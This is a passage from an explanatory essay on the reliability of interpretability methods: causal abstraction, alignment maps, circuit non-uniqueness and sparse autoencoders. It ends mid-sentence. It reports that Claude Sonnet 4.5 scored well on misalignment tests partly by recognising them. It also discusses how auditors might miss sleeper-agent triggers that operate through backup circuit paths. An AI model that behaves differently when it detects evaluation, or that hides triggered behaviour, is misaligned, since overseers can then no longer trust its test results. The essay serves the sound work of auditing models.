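Smith and colleagues also used the SAEs to inspect their training data. By looking at which latents separated harmful from harmless prompts, they found that only the harmless prompts contained questions. They removed this and similar clues before the final comparison, which probably helped the linear probe. Like Barez and colleagues, Nanda now values SAEs mainly for exploration.

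### When a proxy stops tracking its goal

Google DeepMind's team accepts that proxy tasks are subject to Goodhart's law, according to which a measure becomes less reliable when people optimise for it. A lie detector that recognises only explicit admissions, such as "I should lie now", could do very well on a benchmark and still miss strategic deception. The team advises researchers to look regularly for ways a method could succeed on the proxy without advancing the ultimate goal, to try different data, and to replace the proxy if necessary.

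This advice is sensible, but it only works if researchers notice the problem. Anthropic's misalignment tests were also a proxy that had drifted from what it was meant to measure, since Sonnet 4.5 did well partly because it recognised them. The warning was obvious because the model's outputs kept mentioning that it was in a test. A model that recognised the tests without mentioning it could have produced the same 0%.

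Researchers can also check a proxy only on existing models. To rely on it for later models, they have to assume those will be similar in the ways that matter. The team thinks that if dangerous systems arrive soon, the first ones will probably resemble current language models. This is reasonable, but tests on current models can't confirm it. The pragmatic argument therefore also depends on an assumption about untested cases, though not one about features and directions.

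### Rival explanations that pass the same proxy

Joshi and colleagues argue that pragmatic researchers can't avoid asking what is inside the model. They say success on a proxy supports a broader conclusion only if it rules out other explanations of the model's internals that are also consistent with that success but would mean failure at the real goal. They argue that SAE probes failed on unfamiliar data because the training data did not determine which features would continue to work.

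The living room latent fits their account. A detector for the English phrase and a detector for the concept in any language do equally well on English sentences, and the researchers found out which one they had by translating the sentences. A varied enough test can eliminate a rival explanation without a theorem about which explanations are possible.

Good generalisation doesn't require a proof of identifiability either. The linear probe for harmful intent worked almost perfectly on new jailbreaks, although nothing guaranteed that it had found the model's own concept. Joshi and colleagues could reply that nobody knew it would work on them before running the test, and that it is still unknown where the probe will fail.

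This matters more to an auditor worried about a sleeper agent than to a developer, who can retrain the probe when a new jailbreak defeats it. In the auditor's case, the rival explanations may lead to different predictions only for inputs containing a trigger that nobody has tried.

### Does the pragmatic approach neglect basic science?

Richard Ngo, an AI safety researcher, raised a different objection in a comment on Google DeepMind's post. He argued that planning research around its expected impact steers people away from the most important discoveries. Newton and Darwin could hardly have predicted how their theories would change the world, and might never have developed them if they had considered only plans that would have an impact within ten years.

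Nanda's team partly agrees. It accepts that undirected research may produce the biggest breakthroughs, and it wants some researchers to do it, but it thinks too many are already drawn to such work by taste. It advises researchers to explore freely for a fixed time, two weeks in its own case, and then look for an objective test of what they found. Two weeks would be too short for some questions. For example, a theory of how training produces features could take years to yield its first testable prediction. The team allows longer periods for research that is slow by nature.

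Later in the discussion, Ngo distinguished scientific approaches to alignment from engineering ones. In Ngo's view, one mark of a scientific approach is that if it works, people will know in advance that it works. A defender of incremental work replied with a list of methods that might prevent a catastrophe, including monitoring models' chains of thought, but conceded that people might not know beforehand whether these methods would work.

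This point is more relevant to safety claims than the example of Newton is. Someone who wants to reduce risk can reasonably use a method that will probably work, but a regulator deciding whether to permit a release needs to know how far to trust the method before anything goes wrong. No existing theory gives the regulator that knowledge about language models either. Ngo's argument is therefore a good reason to support basic research, but it doesn't weaken the practical evidence.

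### The steam engine analogy

*Singular Learning Theory and AI Safety* (Hoogland, 2025) defends theory by comparing AI to the steam engine. Engineers improved early engines by trial and error, and the engines became more dangerous as pressures rose. In 1817 a boat's boiler exploded at Norwich and killed ten people. A committee of the House of Commons investigated and recommended safety valves, pressure tests, and wrought iron instead of cast iron. It also asked for long-term research into what happens at higher temperatures and pressures. Over the following decades, scientists developed thermodynamics and theories of why mechanical systems suddenly break.

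Hoogland thinks AI is now at a similar stage, with guardrails as its safety valves and tests for dangerous capabilities as its pressure tests, but that a theory will be necessary as AI systems become less like anything people have experience with.

The same history supports the pragmatic researchers' view. The committee's practical remedies didn't depend on thermodynamics, which came decades later. Engineers discovered by experiment that higher temperatures and pressures made engines more efficient, which gave theorists a pattern to explain. If interpretability develops in the same way, a later theory may start from the results of steering experiments and failed SAE probes.

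The analogy with boiler testing is weakest in the two respects that matter most to an auditor. Engineers can expect a boiler that withstands twice its normal pressure to withstand normal pressure, and testing it doesn't change the pressure at which it bursts. Neither is true of language models. Sonnet 4.5 behaved differently on some tests partly because it detected that they were tests, though steering can at least reveal this problem. Prompts also don't lie on a single scale of severity, so nobody can find a model's limit by gradually making them more severe.

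## Whether causal tests work without an assumption about representation

Researchers who trust practical tests rely most on causal ones, such as ablation and patching. One important family of causal tests needs an assumption about how the model represents information, even though such tests seem to need none. Without that assumption, a network can pass the test for an algorithm that it doesn't use.

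### Matching a network to an algorithm

Causal abstraction is a formal way of comparing a neural network with a simpler algorithm. The algorithm consists of variables, each computed from earlier ones. It abstracts the network if some translation τ turns the network's states into values of the algorithm's variables, and

τ(network after intervention i) = algorithm after the matching intervention ω(i).

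In words, changing the network and then translating to the algorithm gives the same result as translating first and then making the matching change in the algorithm. *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) points out that this agreement doesn't show where the network represents each variable. So researchers usually also assign each variable its own part of the network.

Take a task that psychologists use to study abstract thought. Someone sees two pairs of symbols and answers "yes" if both pairs match or if neither does. A two-step algorithm first checks each pair separately, then checks whether the two verdicts agree. Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, build a small network by hand that follows this algorithm when every symbol is 0 or 1. Its first layer has four neurons:

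h₁ = ReLU(x₁ − x₂), h₂ = ReLU(x₂ − x₁), h₃ = ReLU(x₃ − x₄), h₄ = ReLU(x₄ − x₃).

The neurons h₁ and h₂ are both zero exactly when the left pair matches, and the same holds for h₃ and h₄ with the right pair. For brevity, suppose the rest of the network answers "yes" when h₁ + h₂ = h₃ + h₄.

An interchange intervention is activation patching applied to the neurons assigned to one variable of the algorithm. It copies their activations from one run, called the source, into another, called the base. Here the variable is the verdict on the left pair, and its neurons are h₁ and h₂.

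| Run | Input | Left pair | Right pair | h₁ to h₄ | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 1, 1, 0, 1 | match | mismatch | 0, 0, 0, 1 | no |
| Source | 1, 0, 0, 0 | mismatch | match | 1, 0, 0, 0 | no |
| Base with the source's left verdict | 1, 1, 0, 1 | mismatch | mismatch | 1, 0, 0, 1 | yes |

After the swap, the algorithm predicts "yes" and the network answers "yes". Both original runs ended in "no", so a network couldn't pass this test by repeating its answer from either run.

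Trained networks rarely keep a variable in neurons of its own. Researchers therefore use an alignment map φ, a reversible function that rewrites an activation as a new list of coordinates, and assign some of those coordinates to each variable. The intervention then has three steps:

1. Apply φ to the base activation and the source activation.
2. Copy the coordinates assigned to the variable from the source to the base.
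3. Apply φ⁻¹ to the result and let the network finish.

In the most common method, distributed alignment search, researchers train φ so that the network's answers after such swaps match the algorithm's. They then report the interchange-intervention accuracy (IIA), the share of new swaps on which the network gives the algorithm's answer. Because φ is usually a rotation, they look for each variable along directions in activation space, as the linear representation hypothesis suggests.

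### How an unrestricted map passes the test by itself

Nothing in the definition of causal abstraction requires φ to be a rotation. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, worked out what happens when φ can be any reversible function. They proved that any algorithm for a task then perfectly abstracts any network that meets five conditions:

- The possible inputs can be listed one after another, as texts can.
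- The network is input-injective, meaning that two different inputs never produce the same activation at any layer. Each activation therefore still identifies the input it came from.
- The network is output-surjective, meaning that at every layer and for every possible answer, some activation would make the remaining layers give that answer. No real input has to produce this activation.
- The network has enough layers and neurons to fit the algorithm's steps, with at least one neuron to spare in each layer.
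- The network solves the task.

These conditions are fairly mild. Sutter and colleagues prove that a transformer with random weights is input-injective with probability one, if it calculates with exact real numbers. In a small trained network, they found that no two of 1.28 million inputs produced the same activations. Output-surjectivity can fail in theory for models with large vocabularies, but seems to hold in practice.

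The proof builds φ layer by layer. It first gives every activation that can occur a code made of numbers, chosen so that each coordinate alone identifies the activation. Suppose there are two coordinates, the first assigned to the left verdict and the second spare. The base from the example might get the code (17, 17) and the source (42, 42). Replacing the base's first coordinate with the source's produces (42, 17).

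No input has the code (42, 17), so whoever builds the map can choose where φ⁻¹ sends it. The 42 identifies the source, whose left pair didn't match, and the 17 identifies the base, whose right pair didn't match either, so the algorithm's answer is "yes". Output-surjectivity guarantees that some activation makes the rest of the network output "yes", and the proof sends (42, 17) to such an activation. Because networks are continuous, a whole region of activations gives the same answer, so each mixed code can have its own activation and φ stays reversible.

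The builder of the map worked out the "yes" in advance. The network only had to keep its inputs distinct up to this layer and be able to produce either answer after it, whether or not it ever compared the two pairs.

In a layer of 16 neurons, 120 numbers completely determine a rotation. They also determine what its inverse does to every mixture, so nobody can choose the result of each swap separately.

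### Perfect scores on untrained networks

A proof that a map exists doesn't show that anyone could find it. Sutter and colleagues therefore trained three kinds of map: the identity (which looks for variables in individual neurons), rotations, and reversible neural networks of various sizes.

The networks for the task with two pairs had three layers of 16 neurons and answered correctly more than 99% of the time. With rotations, IIA for the two-step algorithm fell substantially in the third layer, but with a ten-layer nonlinear map it was close to perfect in all three layers. The drop with rotations therefore may not show where the network keeps its verdicts. On networks with random weights, the most complex map exceeded 80% IIA in the best of five runs, where guessing would score about 50%.

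They also tested language models on indirect object identification. Given "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to", a model should continue with "Juana". The proposed algorithm uses one variable to record whether the second sentence repeats the first name or the second, then answers with the other name. The models were from the Pythia family and had 31 million to 410 million parameters. Nonlinear maps reached 100% IIA at every model size when the weights were random.

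Only the two larger models learned the task in training, but the researchers could also align the algorithm with the trained 31-million- and 70-million-parameter models. These two scored lower than before training, perhaps because training had squeezed their activations into fewer directions, which makes the input harder to recover. The theorem doesn't cover these two models, because it applies only to models that solve the task.

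As the largest model trained, simpler maps became enough to reach a high IIA. An eight-layer map had nearly perfect IIA at every checkpoint, including those before around step 3,000, when the model began to solve the task. Maps with one or two layers reached perfect scores only later, and rotations came close only in the fully trained model, roughly following the model's own accuracy. Sutter and colleagues say they can't formally justify concluding that the model gradually learned the algorithm and stored its variable linearly, though they find that interpretation appealing. Rotations also sometimes scored higher than the model's own accuracy, so even they may have learned part of the task.

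Flexible maps didn't always succeed. One algorithm for the task with two pairs stores the first symbol and does all the comparing in the last step. A perfect map for it must exist if the conditions hold, but IIA stayed near 50%. A map could be trained to over 99% on 1,000 examples, but with the full set of 1.28 million, it didn't exceed 55% even on its training examples. The map was probably too small to implement the complicated function that the proof describes.

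### Where a restriction on the map could come from

A high IIA is therefore evidence for an algorithm only if something limits the map. One step in the case for theory is that researchers need an assumption about representation to extend their results to untested inputs. The need for a limit strengthens this step, because with an unrestricted map researchers need such an assumption even to interpret results on the inputs they tested.

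But the proof fails under any restriction that stops the map from setting each result separately, so the restriction doesn't have to be linearity or come from a theory of learning. Linearity is the usual choice, but if a network stores a variable nonlinearly, as researchers believe some do, a rotation may miss it. Sutter and colleagues call this the non-linear representation dilemma.

Researchers can build networks whose algorithm they know, so experiments can help them choose a restriction. Sutter and colleagues did this using a task with three pairs of symbols. P, Q and R record whether each pair matches, and the correct answer is (P and Q) or (Q and R). This always equals Q and (P or R), so two algorithms with different intermediate variables give identical answers. For each algorithm, the researchers trained a set of networks to use it in the second layer, then tested both sets for both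 algorithms.

| Algorithm the network uses | IIA of that algorithm, rotation | IIA of the other algorithm, rotation | Nonlinear map |
|---|---|---|---|
| (P and Q) or (Q and R) | about 100% | about 75% | almost no difference between the two |
| Q and (P or R) | about 100% | about 65% | perfect for both |

Tests using rotations identified the right algorithm both times, while tests using nonlinear maps could not distinguish the two. This is experimental evidence for restricting the map, rather than an argument from learning theory. But the setup favoured rotations, because the researchers had trained the networks to keep the variables in particular neurons. Rotations might work less well on a network that developed its own representation in ordinary training.

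### Penalising complexity and comparing with random networks

Researchers could allow nonlinear maps but prefer the simplest map that works. They would then have to decide how much an extra layer must improve accuracy to justify the added complexity. If a rotation scores 90% and a one-layer nonlinear map scores 100%, the network may store the variable slightly nonlinearly, or the extra layer may be computing part of the algorithm.

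Researchers who train probes had the same argument years earlier. According to Sutter and colleagues, those researchers proposed measuring how much a probe can memorise, plotting accuracy against complexity, and counting the bits needed to describe the probe and its errors. None of these proposals settled the argument. A complexity penalty also assumes that networks store their variables in ways that are simple by the chosen measure. A theory of simplicity bias might one day justify that assumption, so this is one place where learning theory could be useful.

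Comparison with a random network is easier to carry out. If the same kind of map scores 100% on a model with random weights, a score of 100% on the trained model is no evidence that training produced the algorithm. This check would have revealed this problem in the nonlinear results on indirect object identification. But it is only a minimum standard. The networks with three pairs of symbols had learned their task, and nonlinear maps still indicated an algorithm that the networks didn't use.

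### Asking the map to work on new inputs

Because the map can overfit, another remedy is to test it on inputs unlike those used to train it. In the main experiment on indirect object identification, the test sentences were new, but their names had also appeared in training. Sutter and colleagues repeated the experiment on the 410-million-parameter model, using different names for training and testing. No map then worked on the random network. On the trained network, the nonlinear map still scored 100% and the rotation scored reasonably high.

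This is the most encouraging result for people who think causal tests are enough. Requiring maps to generalise removed the false positive without requiring them to be linear. But the result depended on which inputs the researchers held out, since testing on new sentences alone had not removed the false positive. Nonlinear maps also scored well for the wrong algorithm on freshly sampled inputs in the experiment with three pairs.

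Geiger and colleagues, whose group developed much of the theory of causal abstraction, also centre their reply to the theorem on generalisation. They accept that if any map is allowed, every network that meets the conditions implements every algorithm for its task, at least in a minimal sense of "implements". They keep this sense because the map would let someone control the network perfectly in the algorithm's terms. But they deny that all such implementations are explanatory.

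The dispute has a history in philosophy, where Hilary Putnam and John Searle argued that loose definitions of computation make it trivially easy for a physical system to count as implementing a program. Later philosophers also required the system's parts to have the right causal relations. Geiger and colleagues consider Sutter's theorem a stronger version of the old argument because it holds even with that requirement.

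Geiger and colleagues think a good explanation should also predict what happens in new cases. Suppose a child learns the two-pairs task with shapes and faces. If the child really uses the two-step algorithm, the skill should carry over to a pair of arrows, as long as the child can tell up from down. If it doesn't, the child had no general idea of sameness, even if the algorithm matched every earlier answer. Geiger and colleagues cite work by Huang and colleagues in which variables located with linear maps helped predict how language models behaved on task variants where other prediction methods could fail.

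Geiger and colleagues reply that the evidence for a restriction is a successful prediction, as pragmatic researchers would want. But they also say that predicting unobserved behaviour requires more knowledge of how a system works, "and specifically how the system learns". A map built from coordinates the network doesn't use is unlikely to handle new inputs correctly, and knowing how networks learn could help identify the coordinates they do use. Geiger and colleagues don't claim that such knowledge must come first, and they expect the right restriction to differ between kinds of system and task.

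The researchers are also somewhat reassured that the unnatural maps were hard to find. That is reasonable for the algorithm that stores the first symbol, but less so for indirect object identification, where they found maps for random networks of every size.

### Linear maps can mislead too

In late 2026, some of the same researchers showed in *Parasite Features* (Sutter, Yao and colleagues, 2026) that linearity doesn't fully solve the problem. The paper describes how a linear map can connect two unrelated directions, one that distinguishes the inputs and one that steers the output.

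Suppose a toy model uses two numbers, g and v. The first records the gender of a sentence's subject, with g = −1 for "the man" and g = +1 for "the woman". The second controls the verb, which is plural when v is positive. English verbs don't depend on the subject's gender, so v = −1 for both subjects and the model outputs "is". A linear map can convert these numbers to u = g and w = v − g, and it is reversible because v = w + u. For "the man", u = −1 and w = 0. Copying u = 1 from "the woman" while keeping w = 0 gives v = 0 + 1 = 1, and the model outputs "are". The swap makes it look as though the model uses gender to choose between singular and plural, but the map created that connection.

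The researchers prove that invertible linear maps can do this whenever both directions exist and the activations are separated widely enough. They prove a similar result for rotations under stricter conditions. In experiments, they used a rotation followed by a linear map on just two coordinates to make the subject's gender control whether the language model Pythia-1B preferred singular or plural verbs.

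A second result looked more plausible. When Llama 3.1 8B adds 27 and 64, it might use a variable that records whether to carry a one. Rotations had failed to find this variable, but the slightly more flexible map found two dimensions that appeared to contain it. Swapping their values changed the tens digit as predicted. However, deleting those two dimensions lowered accuracy on two-digit sums only from 99.1% to 98.8%, while deleting random pairs of dimensions left it at 99.1%. The model therefore barely needs the supposed carry variable, unless later layers make up for its loss.

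A second check supported the same conclusion. The researchers moved activations to many points in the two-dimensional space and recorded the outputs. One direction separated sums with a carry from sums without one, and moving along a perpendicular direction changed the answer. When they repeated this for a genuine feature, subject-verb agreement, inputs with singular and plural subjects already lay in the regions that produced the matching verbs.

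These checks are experiments too, and they needed no theory of learning. They count in favour of testing, provided researchers run several different tests and don't stop at a high IIA. Even then, more than one algorithm may pass every test, as Méloux and colleagues have shown for small networks.

### Do ablation and steering escape?

Ablation and ordinary steering don't use a trained alignment map, so the theorem doesn't apply to them. If a researcher switches off an attention head and the model stops completing repeated sequences, that result can't have come from a flexible map. Researchers can also show that steering with a vector changes behavior without assuming what the vector represents. In Anthropic's tests, for example, steering against certain vectors made Claude Sonnet 4.5 misbehave more often.

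The problem returns when researchers say what the component or vector means. Sutter, Yao and colleagues speculate that a probe could pick out a direction that tracks one concept but happens to steer an unrelated output. Anthropic had a similar worry that some vectors mixed evaluation awareness with ethical behaviour.

Makelov and colleagues had raised a related concern about patching a single direction. Suppose the base activation is (−1, 0) and the source is (1, 0). Later layers ignore the first coordinate and respond to the second, which is always zero on ordinary inputs. Copying the source's component along the diagonal (0.71, 0.71) into the base changes the base to (0, 1), which activates a pathway the model doesn't normally use. The output changes, and a researcher might wrongly conclude that the model uses the first coordinate.

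Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) argue in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments* that this definition of an illusion is too broad, because it also covers intuitive and desirable explanations. Both sides accept that the edit changes the output, but they disagree about which explanations count as faithful.

Ablation also requires a choice of what to remove. In the experiments on pairs of symbols, the identity map, which is limited to individual neurons, generally had the lowest IIA, even though the variables could be found with rotations in the same networks. If an auditor switches off groups of neurons, sees no effect and reports that a variable is absent, they are assuming that the network keeps its variables in separate neurons.

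## Whether an explanation must be unique

Two explanations of the same network can both pass a causal test, and often they are compatible. If one person says that a calculator adds numbers and another says that it works through the digits from right to left, carrying a one when needed, they can both be right, because the first describes what the calculator computes and the second describes how. *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Ayonrinde and Jaburi, 2025) takes this distinction from the vision scientist David Marr, who treated the hardware as a third level. But someone who says that the calculator looks up every sum in a stored table contradicts the second description, because both describe how it computes.

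In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025), Méloux, Portet and colleagues call two explanations incompatible if they have the same goal and simplify the network in the same way, but propose different algorithms or place one algorithm in different parts of the network. An explanation is identifiable if the evidence rules out every explanation incompatible with it. According to *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025), identifiability depends on which questions researchers ask about the network, which explanations they allow, and how they measure error. These choices define the task, which is identifiable if exactly one allowed explanation has the lowest average error, ignoring differences that don't matter. The same network can therefore have an identifiable explanation under one set of experiments but not under another.

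### Two paths to the same output

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* gives a small example. A network has an input X, which is 0 or 1, and two internal nodes, A and B, which both copy X. The network outputs 1 if A or B is 1. To test a circuit, a researcher sets every node outside it to zero and checks whether the output is still right.

| Input X | Intervention | Network's output | Circuit with A only | Circuit with B only | Circuit with both |
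|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | none | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | none | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0 | set A to 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 0 | set B to 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

The usual test covers only the first two rows, and all three circuits pass it. Choosing the smallest circuit discards the only complete description and leaves A and B tied. No general preference for simplicity can break the tie, since swapping A and B leaves the network unchanged.

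Interventions on single nodes rule out both the circuit with only A and the circuit with only B. When X is 0 and the researcher sets A to 1, the network outputs 1, but the circuit with only B predicts 0 because it leaves out A. Setting B to 1 instead produces the same mismatch for the circuit with only A.

The interventions to try are obvious here. In a large network, though, a backup path may operate only on certain inputs, and nobody has a general method for finding the interventions that would reveal it.

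### Every explanation of a tiny network

Méloux and colleagues wanted to know how many explanations survive when researchers check all the candidates. They trained a network with two hidden layers of three neurons to compute XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. A network could do this in several ways. For example, it could check that at least one input is 1 and that they aren't both 1, or it could check separately whether only the first input is 1 and whether only the second is, and output 1 if either is true.

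They searched in two directions. First, they tested every possible circuit and found 85 that computed XOR perfectly on their own. They then listed the ways to label each circuit's neurons as logic gates that fitted the activations, and found an average of 535.8 per circuit, or about 45,500 in total.

In the second search, they started from two algorithms for XOR and looked for groups of neurons that could hold each algorithm's intermediate results. They scored each candidate placement by interchange-intervention accuracy. Both algorithms had placements with perfect scores, 159 in total.

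The 85 circuits are less worrying because the test checks only whether a circuit works alone, and a network with spare paths will have many that do. The 159 placements are harder to dismiss because they passed a test that uses interchange interventions, which resolved the example with A and B. They also did not come from training a flexible alignment map, which caused the problem that Sutter and colleagues identified.

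Larger networks had more explanations. As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000, and the median number of perfect placements from 8 to 3,700. Fewer than 2% of the networks had exactly one placement, and none had exactly one circuit interpretation. Training a network to compute up to four logic gates at once reduced the number of explanations, perhaps because the network had less spare capacity. Language models learn far more tasks, but they also have far more components, so we can't tell from these experiments how many explanations a language model would have.

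### Alternative circuits in language models

Nobody can list every circuit in a language model, but Yavuz (2026), in *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, checked every subset of some small groups of neurons. The models answered two-step questions, such as one that leads from *The Lion King* to its main character, Simba, and then to Scar. For each question, Yavuz chose 12 neurons and replaced their activations with those from the first step alone ("Who is the main character of The Lion King?"). This often made the model prefer the first step's answer ("Simba") to the final answer ("Scar"). Yavuz then repeated the edit with each of the 4,096 subsets of the 12 neurons.

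Across three models with 1 to 1.7 billion parameters, the full group of neurons changed the preferred answer on 28 questions. On 17 of these, each of two subsets with no neurons in common could change the answer alone. This was more common when the model had been less confident of the right answer, although Yavuz chose the cut-off for "confident" after seeing some of the results.

The neurons' effects roughly added up, so each of these subsets may have been a large enough share of one mechanism, rather than a rival explanation. *All Circuits Lead to Rome* (2026) proves that something similar should happen when a model's output is approximately a sum of contributions from its connections. There are so many possible sets of connections that some very different sets must have almost the same total.

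Yavuz also found a group of 12 neurons that passed several standard checks but didn't seem to carry any relevant information. Setting them to zero while a small model answered questions about capital cities reduced its preference for the right answer by 27%, but zeroing random neurons had almost no effect. Yet replacing the 12 neurons' activations with those from questions about other capitals changed almost nothing. The neurons apparently supplied a nearly constant signal that the model needed for any question of this kind.

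### Would two analysts tell a regulator the same thing?

*Explanation Multiplicity* (Mahale, 2026) tested whether analysts who used the same tool on the same model would report the same explanation. The model was GPT-2 small, and the task was indirect object identification. Mahale varied seven choices an analyst must make, such as how to ablate components, how to score a circuit and how large a circuit to allow. Every option came from a published implementation, and Mahale registered the plan before running the main experiment.

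This gave 15,840 combinations of settings, of which 7,561 produced a circuit. A fixed program turned each circuit into a short statement about whether the behaviour depends mainly on early, middle or late layers and how widely it is spread.

| Circuits compared | Pairs with different statements |
|---|---|
| All circuits | 73.2% |
| Circuits scored with the same metric | 59.4% |
| Circuits of the same size | 27.5% |
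| Random circuits of the same size | 42.3% |

The most common statement, from 41.1% of the circuits, attributed the behaviour to early layers, and the second most common, from 28.5%, to late layers. The median pair of circuits shared only 4% of their edges (the connections between components).

The last two rows show that the method finds something real, since its circuits agree more on average than random ones of equal size. But agreement varies a lot with circuit size. Circuits with 5,000 or more edges all led to the same statement, but so did random ones, because a circuit that large touches nearly every component. Among circuits with up to 2,000 edges, the disagreement at a given size was between 34% and 58%.

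### One mechanism or many?

Different circuits don't necessarily mean different mechanisms. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) extracted 75 circuits from five Pythia models that were copying sequences of tokens. The circuits looked different when the researchers varied how common the tokens were. But a circuit found with rare tokens also worked on common ones, and in all but the smallest model, the connections shared by most conditions were enough for at least 99% of the circuits' performance. Repeating the search with equally common tokens also gave different circuits. To check that their tests could detect a real difference, the researchers trained small models to follow one of two rules depending on a cue, and the tests distinguished the two mechanisms.

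Mahale argues that this doesn't explain the disagreement in GPT-2 small, because those circuits were not interchangeable. Interchangeable circuits should make their mistakes on the same examples, but the agreement between these circuits was only 0.015 on Cohen's kappa, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

That figure is less decisive than it looks, because the smallest circuits were right on only about half of the examples, and about a third of all the circuits had just ten edges. Such circuits disagree partly because they are bad explanations, which is a different problem from having several good ones. The most accurate circuits were right about 95% of the time, so their low kappa means only that their few mistakes fell on different examples. Mahale's experiment shows that reasonable settings can lead to contradictory reports, but it doesn't show that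 GPT-2 small has several equally good explanations. It also covers only one model and one task. Mahale has registered a replication on Pythia-160M but had not run it when the paper appeared in August 2026.

### Sparse autoencoders with different random seeds

SAEs have a similar problem. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained two SAEs on the same activations in the same order, changing only the random starting weights. They paired latents across the two SAEs to make the pairs as similar as possible. They counted a latent as shared if its encoder and decoder directions both matched the same partner with cosine similarity of at least 0.7.

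On Pythia-160M, the SAEs had about 32,000 latents and shared 42% of them. On Llama 3 8B, with about 131,000 latents, they shared only 30%. Training more SAEs on Pythia slowly reduced the share of latents without a match, but with nine SAEs, about 35% of an SAE's latents still had no match in any of the others. Peng and colleagues found more agreement in embedding models, but they looked for the latents of a small SAE in larger ones, which offer more candidates for a match.

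Some of the unmatched latents were easy to interpret, including one that responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases. A researcher who trained a single SAE could therefore miss a meaningful latent by chance. Agreement was higher among SAEs trained with a sparsity penalty than among those that keep the k most active latents, and it was lower for larger dictionaries.

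Later work suggests that much of the disagreement is fairly harmless. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) found in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* that the latents that reappear across seeds are responsible for most of an SAE's ability to reconstruct activations and preserve the model's predictions, while each unstable latent has little effect on its own. In artificial data, two SAEs could find the same small subspace but divide it into different directions. In that case, the disagreement matters only to someone who treats each direction as a separate concept.

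Unfortunately, the unstable latents mostly respond to rare, superficial patterns in the text, and a sleeper agent's trigger could be just such a pattern.

Part of the instability comes from the SAE's encoder. *Beyond SAEs* (2026) replaced it with a separate search for the best sparse combination of directions for each activation, which made dictionaries much more consistent across seeds in language and vision models. But the multi-step encoder that Nelson and colleagues tried didn't help on Pythia.

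### Finding features in a network that has learned nothing

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* takes its title from a 2009 study in which researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people. A standard analysis did not correct for the many comparisons it made, so it found regions of the salmon's brain that appeared to respond to the people's emotions.

Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, ran a comparable check on SAEs. They replaced the parameters of Pythia models with random numbers and trained SAEs on the activations. A language model then described each sampled latent and used the description to judge which tokens activated it. In the largest model, with 6.9 billion parameters, these judgments scored about as well for the random networks as for the trained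 one. The trained network had a larger advantage in smaller models. Scores fell almost to chance only when the researchers gave each token a new random vector every time it appeared.

A random network still gives different words different activations, so an SAE can learn a latent for a single word, such as "trainers". A description of that latent will be accurate even though the network has learned nothing. In the trained models, latents in later layers responded to a wider range of tokens, and some of these latents still fitted one description. Heap and colleagues' result means that a good score for readable latents is weak evidence that the latents reflect something the model learned. Heap and colleagues don't conclude from this that SAEs fail on trained models.

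The same comparison is useful for probes. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* reports that probes for the sentiment of film reviews beat guessing at every layer of the language model BERT, but did not significantly beat probes on 100 copies of BERT with random weights at any layer. In the last layers of Pythia-160M, however, probes for the latitude and longitude of places clearly outperformed probes on networks that kept the trained word vectors and randomised everything else. The test takes little computation, since 20 random networks are enough to reach the usual 5% level of significance, but as with alignment maps, passing it is only a minimum standard.

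### When uniqueness matters

Méloux and colleagues point out that physicists use two formulations of classical mechanics, Lagrangian and Hamiltonian, which start from different quantities and make the same predictions. If all the explanations of a network that haven't been ruled out predict the same results for every intervention anyone will carry out, it makes no practical difference which one a researcher uses. A developer who wants to steer a model and can measure the result is often in this position.

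An auditor may need more than an explanation that reproduces the network's behaviour. Suppose that in the network with two paths, X records whether a prompt contains a trigger, and an output of 1 is harmful behaviour. The auditor finds the circuit with only A, confirms that it reproduces the behaviour, and disables A. The network still misbehaves through B. The explanations with A only, B only and both predict the same output on every ordinary run, but they make different predictions about whether disabling A will work. Testing the repair would reveal the problem, unless B operated only on prompts that nobody had tried.

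Ayonrinde and Jaburi argue that every network has a unique "ur-explanation", an ideal account of its behaviour in terms of the structure it has learned. Even if they are right, an auditor still needs evidence that distinguishes this explanation from competing ones.

But an auditor doesn't always need the whole explanation. He, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Same behavior, different mechanism*, work out when experiments can certify a single claim about a mechanism. They define a distance D, the average amount of information per trial that separates the real mechanism from the most similar one for which the claim is false. If D is above zero, experiments can certify the claim, and a procedure that is sure to do so needs at least

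log(1/α) / D

trials on average, where α is the allowed chance of certifying a false claim. With α = 0.05 and D = 0.1, that is about 30 trials. An example of such a claim is that some set of at most three attention heads is enough to carry the answer to a task. It can be true even if several sets would do. In seven language models with up to 7.6 billion parameters, He and colleagues certified 220 of the 223 claims about circuits that they audited.

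If D is zero, no number of trials is enough. D is zero for the claim that a model has no hidden trigger if the experiment never activates the mechanism behind such a trigger.

When the evidence can't separate several explanations, researchers can look for new interventions whose results would differ depending on which explanation is right. They can also exclude some explanations by assuming something such as linearity, which a theory of learning might one day justify. If several still remain, *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* recommends reporting all of them, and an auditor could certify only what they have in common. Mahale proposes a looser rule, under which a provider may file a statement if a large enough share of reasonable settings lead to it. The most lenient version Mahale considered requires 80% of settings, and the most common statement about GPT-2 small reached 41%.

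## What sparse autoencoders leave unexplained

An SAE's reconstruction x̂ doesn't capture all of the original activation x. Researchers call the residual, e = x − x̂, dark matter. They usually report its size as the fraction of variance unexplained, which is the average squared length of e divided by the average squared distance of the activations from their mean. For the SAEs that Templeton and colleagues trained on Claude 3 Sonnet, this fraction was at most 35%.

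Even a small percentage leaves room for a strong signal. Take an activation of norm 10, whose squared norm is 100, and suppose the SAE misses 10% of that. Then ‖e‖² = 10 and ‖e‖ ≈ 3.2. For any direction w of length one,

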